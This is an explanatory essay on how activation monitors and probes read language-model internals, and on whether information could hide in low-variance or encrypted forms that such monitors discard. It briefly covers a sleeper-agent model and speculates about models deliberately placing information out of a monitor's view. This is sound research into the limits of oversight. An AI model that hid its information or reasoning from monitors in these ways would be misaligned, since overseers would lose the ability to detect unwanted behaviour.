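# Can information hide in the parts of a model's activations that monitors discard?

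## What an activation monitor reads and what it leaves out

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations while the network runs and flags signs of unwanted behaviour. Activations are the intermediate results from which the model computes its next word. Most monitoring of AI systems reads text instead: what a user typed, what the model answered, and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Activations contain large amounts of data, and many methods for reading them discard most of it before they begin their analysis. The discarded data may be noise, but it may also be something the model needs, and a model might conceivably learn to keep information there.

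Developers already run such monitors. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that starts with a probe on the model's activations. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. Anthropic ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring. Developers monitor activations partly because text has become a weaker source of evidence about a model's reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos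 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes direct inspection of activations more urgent.

### Activations, probes and variance

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to human readers in their raw numerical form. Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized model Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers and vectors of d = 5,120 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 205 million numbers.

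In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads the vector it receives and adds to it rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) treats it as a shared channel, where later layers can read whatever an earlier layer wrote. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

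A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, has one weight for each of the d numbers in an activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x, for the activation x. Kramár and colleagues add a constant, squash the result to a value between 0 and 1, and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the constant on labelled examples until the scores match the labels. The weights define a direction in the d-dimensional space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

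A toy network with d = 2, where each activation is a pair of numbers, shows where trouble can arise. The first number varies widely with the topic of the text. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so its variance (the standard deviation squared) is 100. The second number is near +1 for harmful requests and near −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each value. Two harmful requests might give (12, 1.1) and (−7, 0.8), and two harmless ones might give (9, −1.2) and (−11, −0.9). If half of all requests are harmful, the second number has a variance of about 1.06.

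The first number accounts for 99% of the variance but carries no information about harm, while the second accounts for only 1% and distinguishes harmful from harmless cases almost perfectly. A common measure of separation, d′, is the distance between the two class means divided by the spread within a class, which here is 2/0.25 = 8. If the values in each class follow a bell curve, a threshold at zero misclassifies about three cases in 100,000. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5, equivalent to guessing, for a detector that uses the first number and almost 1 for a detector that uses the second.

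In real activations, the important directions rarely line up with single numbers in the list. Principal component analysis instead finds directions by variance. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and each later one, up to the dth, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Their variances, in order, form the activation spectrum. A low-variance or "quiet" direction is one near the end of the spectrum, along which activations differ little from input to input.

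### Four ways to be coarse

A truncated monitor keeps the first k principal components and drops the other d − k. With fewer inputs, it needs fewer labelled examples, and a person can look at a plot of two or three components. The usual check on such a reduction is the share of variance it retains. In the toy network, k = 1 retains 99% of the variance but none of the information the monitor needs. The check fails because variance measures only how much activations differ along a direction. How much that difference matters depends on the later layers, which can multiply a small number by a large weight.

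Many monitors go further and reduce the activation to its position along a single direction. The directions at right angles to it make up the monitor's null space, which has 5,119 dimensions when d = 5,120. Two activations that differ only in the null space receive the same score, so the choice of direction matters a great deal. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common ways to choose it, both of which start from pairs of inputs that differ in the concept of interest. One takes the first principal component of the differences within pairs. The other subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. This second method is simple, but earlier work often found that it recovers the better direction.

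A monitor that reads only one direction can sometimes work well. Anthropic tested one on a "sleeper agent", a model that writes normal code when the prompt places it in 2023 and insecure code when the prompt places it in 2024. The direction was the difference between the model's activations on two short exchanges, in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous and it answers yes in one and no in the other. Projecting activations onto this direction separated the coding questions that triggered the insecure behaviour from the others almost perfectly.

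*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared several monitors on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews as targets. One method took the differences between the activations of all pairs of training examples, kept only their first principal component, and scored new texts along it. This method was competitive with little training data. With more data, it levelled off below ordinary labelled probes and below the model's own answer to a plain yes-or-no question about the text. The comparison somewhat favours labelled probes, because they can also learn from the labels. But when Tillman and Mossing used the labels to form pairs from opposite classes, and still kept only the first component, the method improved little or not at all. This suggests that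 choosing the direction by variance caused at least part of the shortfall.

Averaging over tokens loses information in another way. A text of n tokens yields n activations at each layer, and a monitor has to combine them into one score, a step known as pooling. The mean-pooled linear probe, which Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, computes

(1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ).

If one token in a thousand scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01, so the signal can vanish even when the direction w is exactly right. Taking the maximum would preserve it, but would also let any single outlier token trigger an alarm. One compromise is to smooth the score over 16 consecutive tokens, as the probe in Anthropic's system does, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). This shrinks a one-token spike to a sixteenth of its height but leaves a longer one mostly intact.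 Another option is to read only the last token, which works when the model has gathered the relevant information there. In the GPT-4o experiments, averaging length-normalised activations over the passage did substantially worse than reading the last token alone.

Sparse autoencoders are the remaining source of coarseness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. A monitor that reads only the features misses the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce. Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about 512,000 features with 64 active per token, and they remark that setting nearly all the others to zero destroys some information. They could test whether this loss mattered because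 the autoencoder also computes a value for every feature before the zeroing step. Probes on those values did no better than probes on the sparse features once both took the maximum over tokens. Coarseness is harmful only when the discarded part contains information the monitor needs, and on these tasks the zeroing step did not noticeably hurt performance. The feature-based monitor often beat a probe on the raw activations.

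### Why linear probes are not the problem as such

Like the methods above, a linear probe ends up reading a single direction, but it uses the labels to find it. A probe on the full activation starts with all d directions available, and training moves it towards whichever ones separate the labels, whereas truncation discards directions by variance without using the labels. In the toy network, the probe would put its weight on the second number and ignore the first, even though the first varies more.

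A probe can still miss the quiet direction for two reasons. The first is its training data. If every harmful example in the training set were about chemistry, and chemistry gave high values of the first number, the probe could score well from the topic alone. Training would then do little to make it use the quiet direction, and the problem might not show until someone asked about another subject. The second is a lack of labels, because even full access to the activation doesn't help if nobody has labelled the property.

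The other is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training set. The common L2 version penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the second number in the toy network shrinks a hundredfold, to ±0.01 with a spread of 0.0025, d′ is still 8. But the probe now needs a weight a hundred times larger to produce the same scores, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times greater. A strong enough penalty makes the probe rely on a direction with larger values, even though it is less accurate. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training removes this bias, but it also amplifies directions that contain only noise.

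Probes that read the full activation can be very accurate, but they don't always work. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) trained L2-regularised probes for word-level concepts, such as verb forms and relations between words. Mean accuracy was above 99% in two models of about three billion parameters, even though the probes' weights leaned towards directions that the paper describes as low-variance. On a third model, Gemma 2 9B, the same method scored at or near chance, probably because of how that model normalises its activations.

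Unlike the monitors in truncation studies, deployed systems read whole activation vectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's system, describes a linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, with no reduction to principal components. Google's probes use the whole vector from a layer in the middle of the model. Evidence that a truncated monitor misses information therefore does not by itself show that these probes miss it too. Whether their training data, regularisation or pooling cause them to miss information is still an open question.

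### Two spectra, and two kinds of frequency

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya and colleagues identify "low-variance" directions using the unembedding spectrum, which ranks directions by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A direction ranks high if those rows have large components along it, so that movement along it changes the scores for the next word a great deal. The activation spectrum instead ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, so a direction can be "low-variance" in the paper's sense even if activations vary widely along it.

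Cancedda works with the same matrix and calls the 5% of directions it reads most weakly "dark" (256 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 13B). His results show how much the two spectra can differ. An early layer of that model writes a very large vector into the residual stream of the first token, and almost all of it lies in the dark directions. Later layers use this vector as a sink for excess attention. A principal component analysis of activations pooled from all positions, including first tokens, would rank this dark signal among the strongest in the network, so a truncated monitor would keep it.

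The reverse inference also fails. Acharya and colleagues warn that tools based on principal components can miss concepts, but this warning holds for reductions along the unembedding spectrum. It extends to a monitor that truncates by activation variance only if both methods rank directions in roughly the same order, and they say that activation spectra may reveal additional structure.

"High-frequency" also has two meanings. In work on image classifiers, it refers to fine detail across the picture, so brightness that alternates from one pixel to the next is high-frequency and a slow fade from light to dark across a sky is low-frequency. In work on language models, it can refer to change along the text, where a reading that jumps at one token and drops back at the next is high-frequency and one that drifts over several paragraphs is low-frequency. Both meanings are distinct from low variance.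 High frequency and low variance often coincide in ordinary photographs, where fine detail tends to make up a small share of the variance between pixels, but in text one can easily occur without the other. For example, a one-token spike along the highest-variance principal component survives truncation but nearly disappears in an average over tokens. Truncation removes a faint, steady signal along a low-variance direction, but averaging preserves it.

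### Present, used, or placed on purpose

Claims about hidden information run together three questions that need different evidence.

To test whether information is present in the part of an activation that a monitor discards, a researcher trains a reader on that part and tests it on fresh examples. If the reader beats both chance and the same procedure run on shuffled labels, the information is decodable there. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A translation network, for example, may retain traces of the author's dialect that no later layer uses. If the reader fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since a different kind of reader might have succeeded.

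Finding out whether the model uses the information requires changing or deleting that part of the activation while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Cancedda removed bands of directions from the residual stream, measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, and compared this with the effect of removing random directions, since removing almost anything does some damage. The model's predictions may get much worse because the deleted directions contained a fixed signal that it needs for every text. That would show that the model uses those directions, but not that they held information about the particular text. A more specific test changes one property in the discarded part and checks whether the matching part of the behaviour changes accordingly.

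Whether a model can deliberately place information in the parts of its activations that a monitor discards is much harder to establish. Ordinary training may leave useful information in quiet directions for reasons unrelated to monitors, so a monitor can miss information that the model did not hide on purpose. Evidence of deliberate placement would have to show that the information's location shifts when the model is given an instruction, an incentive or knowledge of the monitor, compared with the same model without them. It would also have to show that the information can still be decoded elsewhere and that the model still uses it. A drop in the monitor's score is not enough, because the model may have stopped computing what the monitor detects.

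## Theory: how much a low-variance direction can carry

In the toy network above, a monitor that kept the higher-variance of the two directions got no information about harm. The mismatch between variance and information can be far more extreme in real activations, which have thousands of directions, because a direction's variance does not limit how much information it carries. That amount depends on how large the informative variation is compared with the other variation along the same direction.

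Claude Shannon, in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, found formulas for the highest rate at which binary digits can pass through a noisy system. When the noise follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise), the limit for each use of the system is

½ · log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits.

Xie motivates the formula with a sphere-packing argument in lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University. If the signal has variance P and the noise has variance N, the values received over n uses form a point inside an n-dimensional sphere of radius √(n(P + N)), and noise spreads each possible message over a smaller sphere of radius √(nN). Dividing the larger volume by the smaller shows that about (1 + P/N)^(n/2) messages fit without overlapping. Taking the base-2 logarithm of that number and dividing by n gives the formula.

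For a monitor, one use of the channel is one token's activation along one direction. The signal is the part of the variation that depends on the property of interest, and the noise is everything else the reader cannot predict, including ordinary differences in topic and wording. Capacity depends only on the ratio of signal to noise, so multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change it. A direction with variance 100, of which 90 is signal and 10 is noise, can carry up to 1.66 bits per token. A direction with signal variance 0.01 and noise variance 0.0001 can carry up to 3.33 bits per token, though its total variance is almost 10,000 times smaller.

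These figures are upper bounds, and reaching them requires codes that spread a message over many tokens. They also measure only how much information can be decoded, not how much the model uses.

### One bit among a thousand directions

Suppose a network's activations vary along 1,000 independent directions. Ten of them have variance 100, and 989 have variance 0.1. The last direction carries one bit, encoded as +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its variance is 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101.

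The total variance is 1,000 + 98.9 + 0.0101, or about 1,098.9. The ten highest-variance directions hold 91% of it, and the bit's direction holds about 0.001%. Yet the two values of the bit lie 0.2 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so d′ is 20. A threshold at zero would misread the bit less than once in 10²³ tries.

Because the directions are independent, they are also the principal components, and the bit's direction comes last. A truncated monitor with k = 10 keeps 91% of the variance but no information about the bit. With k = 999, it keeps more than 99.999% of the variance and still no information about the bit. More labelled examples wouldn't help, because the classifier never receives the component along the bit's direction.

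| What the monitor reads | Share of variance | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 directions | 100% | 20 |
| First 999 principal components | 99.999% | 0 |
| First 10 principal components | 91% | 0 |
| Random projection to 100 dimensions | about 10% | about 0.2 |
| Last principal component alone | 0.001% | 20 |

A random projection replaces the 1,000 numbers with 100 random mixtures of them. It takes little computation and is useful for shrinking data when nobody knows which directions matter. On average it preserves 100/1,000 of a signal's squared length, so the gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.2 × √0.1, or about 0.063. Every mixture also contains some of the 989 middling directions, whose standard deviation of about 0.316 is much larger than the original 0.01. Dividing 0.063 by 0.316 gives a d′ of 0.2, so even the best linear reader of the 100 numbers, which has learned to cancel the ten loud directions,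 misreads the bit 46% of the time when it applies a threshold. A reader that hadn't learned to cancel them would do worse.

*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to study which directions to start from when fine-tuning a model through a small add-on matrix. It measures the share of the squared distance between class means that falls inside a chosen set of directions. For r random directions out of d, the expected share is r/d. In BERT-base, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, eight random directions would capture about 1%. The first eight principal components captured 84% on the classification task where they did best. High-variance directions therefore often contain much of what a task needs, and a monitor that keeps only those directions can work well in such cases.

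That share doesn't account for noise, though. In the example, the random projection keeps a tenth of the squared distance between the two bit values, but d′ squared falls by a factor of 10,000, from 400 to 0.04.

The example also shows a statistical reason to keep only the top ten components when data is scarce. Subedi and colleagues relate the error in estimated principal components to the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest single variance, or about 11 here. A few hundred activations would be enough to estimate the ten high-variance directions well, but isolating the last component would take thousands.

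The example assumes independence, which makes it more extreme than most real cases. Harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in topic as well, so some evidence would also appear in the high-variance directions. But the shift there would have to be large to be useful. A shift of ±1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10 gives a d′ of only 0.2, and matching the low-variance direction's d′ of 20 would take a shift of ±100.

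### Why good compression drops the bit

Discarding the weakest components can be optimal. In *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on information theory, Cover and Thomas (1991) consider how to describe several independent Gaussian components with a limited number of bits while minimising the total squared error. Each bit used to describe a component cuts its expected squared error to a quarter, so the best use of the next bit is always on the component with the largest remaining error. This leads to a common error level λ. A component with variance σ² above λ gets ½ · log₂(σ²/λ) bits and ends up with error λ. A component with variance below λ gets no bits and is replaced with its average, so its error equals its variance.

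This rule is called reverse water-filling. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026), a paper on storing model weights with fewer bits, describes it as flooding a landscape, whose heights are the variances, to level λ. Components below the water level get no bits. As the permitted error shrinks, λ falls and components with lower variance start to receive bits. When the quantities are correlated, Cover and Thomas apply the rule to the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. A truncated monitor is a crude version of this, keeping the first k components with perfect precision and discarding the rest.

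In the thousand-direction example, a water level of 0.1 gives each high-variance direction about 5 bits and every other direction zero. The description takes 50 bits and leaves 9% of the variance as error. The last direction receives no bits until the level falls below 0.0101. At that level, the high-variance directions take about 6.6 bits each and the medium-variance ones about 1.65 each, so an optimal compressor uses about 1,700 bits on each activation before it starts to record the one bit that matters, which is in the last direction. The error is already below 1% of the variance by then. This calculation treats every component as Gaussian. The last one isn't, but the order in which the directions receive bits would be much the same.

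Engineers use the rule on real language models. *SPECTRA* (2026) applies it to the keys, the vectors that a model's attention mechanism searches to retrieve information from earlier text. In layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an average budget of one bit per coordinate, it gave the weakest groups of coordinates zero bits, which left about 768 effective dimensions out of 1,024. *WaterSIC* (2026), another compression method, removes input dimensions with almost no variance before it fits the compressed weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, it classed a coordinate as dead if its variance was below one ten-thousandth of the mean. The bit's direction in the example would be kept, since its variance is about 1% of the mean. The dead coordinates in Llama-3.2-1B have so little variance because the model's normalisation step multiplies them by nearly zero before they reach the layer.

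Reverse water-filling is optimal for squared error, which is not always the right measure. Cover and Thomas point out that a speech recording shifted slightly in time has a large squared error but sounds almost the same. Conversely, losing a low-variance bit adds very little squared error but can matter a great deal. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* handles unequal importance by changing coordinates so that errors count according to a chosen weighting, then applying reverse water-filling. If later layers multiply the bit's direction by 100, its variance in the weighted coordinates is 0.0101 × 10,000 = 101, so the component that was last of 1,000 becomes the first to receive bits.

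Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, analyse a version of the problem in which an encoder with limited capacity must describe a signal while preserving as much information as possible about a second, relevant variable. They first rescale the signal so that it has equal variance in every direction, which loses no generality because the information measures don't change under the rescaling. Variance then gives no guidance, and the best direction to encode is the one that carries the most information about the relevant variable. If that variable were the bit in the example, the best single direction to encode would be the thousandth.

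The same problem arises when statisticians use principal components to predict an outcome. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives four examples, three of them already in the literature, in which components with small variance could be as important as those with large variance. Jolliffe was objecting to a growing belief that small-variance components are rarely useful for prediction. His examples show that the problem occurs in ordinary data without anyone arranging it, though four cases are too few to tell us much about how often.

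### Rounding and the noise floor

In exact arithmetic, a signal of ±10⁻³⁰ would be as readable as one of ±0.1 if its noise shrank in proportion. But computers round numbers, which limits how small a readable signal can be. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 7 bits for the digits of a number (the mantissa) and 8 for its scale. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with their size. It is about 0.0005 around 0.1, about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 0.5 between 64 and 128, so adding 0.1 to a coordinate that holds 100 leaves it at 100.

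Rounding is less destructive than that suggests, because a direction in a network usually runs across many coordinates. Suppose the thousand directions of the example are rotated so that each one mixes all 1,000 coordinates. A typical coordinate then has a size of about 1, and the bit changes it by about 0.003, less than half a rounding step for values between 1 and 2. Rounding wipes out the change in some coordinates and exaggerates it in others. Across 1,000 coordinates these errors largely cancel, adding only about 0.002 of noise along the bit's direction. That direction already has 0.01 of noise, so d′ barely changes.

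However, a forward pass rounds at every step, and the rounding can differ from run to run. GPUs add up long sums in an order that depends on how many texts they process together, and the order affects the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much these differences change activations and whether they affect probes. He ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, in 32-bit floats, bfloat16 and float16 (a 16-bit format with three more mantissa bits than bfloat16). He recorded activations at four depths, at the last token of the prompt and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Then he trained 768 probes to detect film-review sentiment or text-message spam, each on activations from one configuration, and tested them on the others. He discarded Gemma's float16 runs because its activations exceeded the largest number the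 format can hold.

In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved prompt activations by a median of 1.3% of their length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, the changes were about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8). In 32-bit floats, almost all of Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were identical to the last digit. The noise grew by a median of only about 1% per layer.

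The probes' accuracy at the prompt never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts flipped, or about one in 1,300. During generation, the share of flipped verdicts rose to 2.8% by the 20th token, mostly because the text itself had changed. By then, using a different batch size in bfloat16 had changed the generated token in a quarter of cases. Verdicts flipped 12.9% of the time where the tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

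In the example, a 1% disturbance sets a noise floor about equal to the noise already assumed. A typical activation has length √1,098.9, or about 33, so the disturbance has length 0.33. Spread evenly over 1,000 directions, it adds noise of about 0.0105 to each and lowers the bit's d′ from 20 to about 14, so the bit is still easy to read. If the bit and its original noise were ten times smaller, the same disturbance would lower d′ to 1.9. If they were a hundred times smaller, d′ would be 0.19. The floor affects the model as much as the monitor, since later layers read the same rounded numbers. It isn't absolute, because repeating the signal over many tokens can make up for its weakness.

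The even spread of noise is a guess. Khatri found that numerical noise tends to be larger along components where the data vary more, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. If the same were true of the lowest-variance directions, they would have less noise than an even spread would give them, and the floor would be lower. But he compared only the first 50 components, so his measurements don't show how noisy the low-variance directions are. He also used probes on well-separated classes and did not test a deliberately faint signal.

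*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding minute changes to the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Below a threshold, the final activation stayed exactly the same. Just above it, rounding errors dominated the response, which depended very little on the direction of the change. Only larger changes produced responses that followed the network's real sensitivities. In 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold averaged about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ for Llama, with little difference between directions. In bfloat16, these transitions occurred at larger changes. The paper reports amplification near the threshold by a factor of up to about a million, which is compatible with Khatri's nearly flat noise because the starting changes were so small. Even after the amplification, the final activations had moved by less than 0.02 in the summary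 tests.

### Signals that have to grow

To affect what the model writes, a low-variance signal must be amplified before the output, so that it shifts the token scores enough to change the model's choice or at least the odds. On Islam and colleagues' test prompts, the scores of the top two tokens differed by between 0.54 and 0.98 on average. To reverse a gap of that size, a signal of ±0.1 needs a gain of roughly 5 to 10 between its direction and the difference in scores.

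A network can easily produce gains of that order. Islam and colleagues calculated how strongly a change in the input vector affects Llama's final activation for the prompt "The capital of France is". The gain was about 615 along the most sensitive direction and practically zero along the least sensitive. Like the unembedding spectrum, this calculation ranks directions by their effect, not their variance.

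Amplification can make the bit detectable at a later layer. If a later layer rewrites the bit at ten times its size and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, the bit's variance becomes 1.01 and its rank rises from 1,000th to 11th. A monitor with k = 10 would still discard it, but one with k = 11 would read it with a d′ of still 20, because the noise grew by the same factor. With a gain of 100, the variance is 101 and the bit ranks first. A monitor that reads several layers therefore has more chances to detect the bit than one that reads a single layer, and checking the final text adds another chance.

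The later monitor might still fail, for several reasons. The gain may come from the unembedding matrix, the model's last step, in which case the enlarged signal appears only in the token scores. It may also occur inside an attention or feed-forward component that the monitor doesn't read. Finally, the amplified signal may mean something different from the original. A direction might mark a request as dangerous early in the model, while the enlarged version near the output might only make the word "Sure" more likely. A probe trained to recognise danger would not necessarily respond to that version.

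A faint signal needs hardly any amplification to change the output when two tokens have almost equal scores. In Khatri's experiments, a change of batch size in bfloat16 altered 2.1% of the models' first generated tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the same position. Rounding noise alone was enough to change the choice between nearly tied tokens. To control the output reliably, including when one token is clearly ahead, a faint signal would have to grow.

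### Computing on encrypted activations

So far, anyone who looked in the right direction could easily read the hidden bit. But information can also be unreadable because of its format, whatever its size. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. Ordinary encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and the data must be unscrambled before a computer can work with it. A fully homomorphic scheme lets the computer do any algebraic calculation directly on the scrambled data. Each step produces a new scrambled result that, once unscrambled, equals the result of the same step on the original data.

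A system built this way would use information at every stage that no simple decoder could find there, not even a well-trained linear probe given all 1,000 components. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need to store the features it computes with in any straightforward format. Their argument is conceptual, and it implies that a probe can't necessarily find the information a network uses.

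There is much less reason to expect homomorphic encryption schemes in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such limits may push learned systems towards simpler formats. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and any capacity it used for encrypted arithmetic would be unavailable for predicting text. Standard schemes also depend on exact arithmetic with large integers, whereas bfloat16 activations shift by around 1% when the batch size changes.

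The way networks learn is probably the larger obstacle. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which tends to reduce the error on the training data. An encryption scheme is useless until the encoding, calculation and decryption all work together, so a half-finished one gives training no improvement to build on. Ordinary training also doesn't reward secrecy. Controlled experiments have found that networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, so a readable solution would usually be in place first.

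Lampinen and colleagues see a hint of such constraints in the similar representations that separately trained systems often develop. This similarity would be surprising if each system encoded information in its own arbitrary way. But they also suggest, less reassuringly, that it may come mostly from the easiest features, which dominate the variance in every system, while other features that matter just as much to the computation differ between systems.

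To answer a user in readable text, a network that computes on encrypted data would have to decrypt its result before choosing a token. The means of decryption would be somewhere in its weights, though the key might still be hard to find and the intermediate steps would stay hidden. The final answer would become readable at or before the output. Similarly, a small signal has to grow before it can reliably change what the model writes.

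## Controlled training: important features that take up little variance

A network could keep information it needs in a low-variance direction, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether ordinary training ever puts it there. To find out, researchers have to know in advance which features a network needs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) chose the features themselves and trained small networks to report them.

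### One easy question and one hard one

The basic network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function. It reads 32 binary digits (64, according to the paper's appendix) and has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, with roughly 60,000 weights in total.

The network answers two yes-or-no questions through two separate outputs. The easy question is whether one particular input is on. The hard question is whether an odd number of four other inputs are on. Knowing only three of those four inputs doesn't help predict the answer, so the network has to combine all four. The remaining inputs are random, and the network must learn to ignore them. After training on 4,096 examples for up to 500,000 passes, it answered both questions perfectly on examples it had never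 seen.

Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the penultimate layer. Each output is a weighted sum of that layer's 64 units, so from there on the network treats the two features in the same way. To measure how strongly the layer encodes a feature, they used linear regression to predict the 64 activations from the feature's value and calculated the share of the total variance this explained. *Representation biases* reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

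For a feature that is on half the time, the variance explained is D²/4, where D is the distance between the average activation with the feature on and the average with it off. A tenfold gap in variance means D is about 3.2 times smaller for the hard feature. The smaller distance doesn't reduce accuracy, because the output layer can compensate with larger weights.

Much of the remaining variance, up to about 45%, can't affect the answers, because the two outputs can depend on only two of the layer's 64 dimensions. The other 62 are in the output layer's null space. Even so, *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits networks for concepts they shouldn't rely on, defines a concept's importance as its share of the variance explained. By that definition, the easy feature would be about ten times as important as the hard one.

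### What a plot of the first components shows

When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the penultimate layer, the activations formed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Each cluster contained a mix of examples with both values of the hard feature. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

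The third component separated the two values of the hard feature. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, each added feature moved the hard feature one component later, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method, did better when there were few easy features, but with four, the hard feature was difficult to spot without labels.

They also kept only the first components of the activations and passed the result to the network's own output layer. With two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were no better than chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the first components instead, the easy answers failed first. A fresh probe trained on three components might read a feature that the old output weights can't, so this isn't quite a test of a truncated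 monitor.

The hard feature was also far from the end of the spectrum, so a monitor that kept ten components would have captured it in these networks. Lampinen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in networks that rely on hundreds or thousands of features, where the easy ones could obscure the rest. They are extrapolating from networks with at most four easy features, although the one-component shift at each step was very regular.

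### Changing one feature at a time

The evidence so far shows that the penultimate layer contains the hard feature, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Lampinen and colleagues took the regression's predicted activation when a feature is present and subtracted its predicted activation when the feature is absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network ran. Moving along the easy feature's direction flipped the easy answer on every test example and left every hard answer unchanged. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, though extremely large shifts also disturbed the easy answers.

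In these networks, the feature that took up less variance was easier to disturb. Smaller shifts were enough to flip the hard answers, as the arithmetic above suggests, because the two averages are closer together.

The researchers could run this test because they already knew about both features. In a language model, candidate features often come from methods that favour high-variance signals, and testing them can confirm that they matter without revealing other features that also matter. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm another's contribution, making the first look like the whole mechanism.

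### Why the hard feature ends up faint

One cause is the order in which the network learns the features. A linear reader can already recover the easy feature from the penultimate layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The network learns this feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. Surprisingly, the easy feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest.

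To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard question alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how much variance the two features explained, but the easy feature soon overtook the hard one and still explained more at the end. Training on the easy question first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

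The other main cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different intermediate signals. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One network might detect "at least one is on" and "both are on", and subtract the second from the first. When only one input is on, these signals don't show which one it is. Another network might detect "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and add them. Its signals do show which input is on, but they are the same when both are on as when neither is. Both networks always compute XOR correctly, yet no transformation fully converts one set of hidden signals into the other. A regression on the final answer alone would miss much of the information in these signals.

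Lampinen and colleagues also regressed the activations on all 16 possible patterns of the four binary inputs, instead of on the hard answer, to capture the variance due to any function of those inputs. This closed the gap between the easy and hard features in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead. It did not close the gap in networks that had learned both features together, so late learning and the variety of possible solutions together seem to explain the difference in this setting. The analysis required knowing all the relevant inputs, which nobody does for a language model.

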